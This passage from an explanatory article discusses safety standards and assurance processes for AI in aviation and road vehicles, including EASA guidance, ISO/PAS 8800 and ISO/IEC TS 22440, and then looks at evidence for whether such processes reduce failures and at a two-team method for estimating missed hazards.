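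The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) describes as the last concept paper in its current plan, extends the guidance to operations with no person present. In a separate account of its approach, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a workable role, training and a means of recovery. The proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, respond to the EU's AI Act. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

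ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, leaves more to the manufacturer. It says "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, as quoted by the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs. It instead sets out principles for an assurance argument specific to each project. BSI, the British standards body, gives the example of a traffic-sign recogniser. Engineers refine its safety requirements, follow the development stages and use the resulting documents as evidence.

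ISO/IEC TS 22440 builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that protects equipment controlled by AI. The convoy would be an example of the second case if learned controllers managed its spacing and a separate conventional brake were responsible for preventing collisions.

These processes depend on a manufacturer or applicant who is responsible for the system. Each car in the convoy has a manufacturer, but the convoy as a whole does not, so no one has to write an assurance case for all five cars together unless a regulator or an agreement between manufacturers assigns the task.

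### Whether these processes reduce failures

There is little direct evidence that these processes make systems with learned components fail less often. The aviation standard has no service record, and EASA gives limited operational experience as one reason for its restrictions. Conventional airliners have an excellent safety record under older standards, but they also have trained crews, careful maintenance and thorough accident investigations. All manufacturers have to meet such standards, so there is no comparable group of airliners developed without them.

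Hobbs and colleagues show that STPA can change a design before anyone builds it, but they did not compare it with another method or count the hazards it missed. In hindsight, the same questions would have been useful in San Francisco. An analyst who asked what happens if a remote operator confirms a dark junction "too late" might then have asked how many cars could be waiting at once. To predict the queue, the analyst would still have needed the number of operators and the rate of requests.

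Physical trials can expose mistakes in the experts' judgement. In another case that Farrell and colleagues describe, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that captures space debris. Some seemed adequate in simulation, but tests on a physical model revealed gaps.

Engineers can also estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, and 12 of these appear on both lists. The second team has found 60 per cent of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. The teams found 23 between them, so about two remain undiscovered.

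This estimate assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. A hazard that both teams miss, such as radar interference, does not affect the calculation. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why separately written programs fail together applies here, because separate teams tend to miss the same difficult hazards. A team with different training, such as radio engineers, would probably be a better check than a third team of control engineers.
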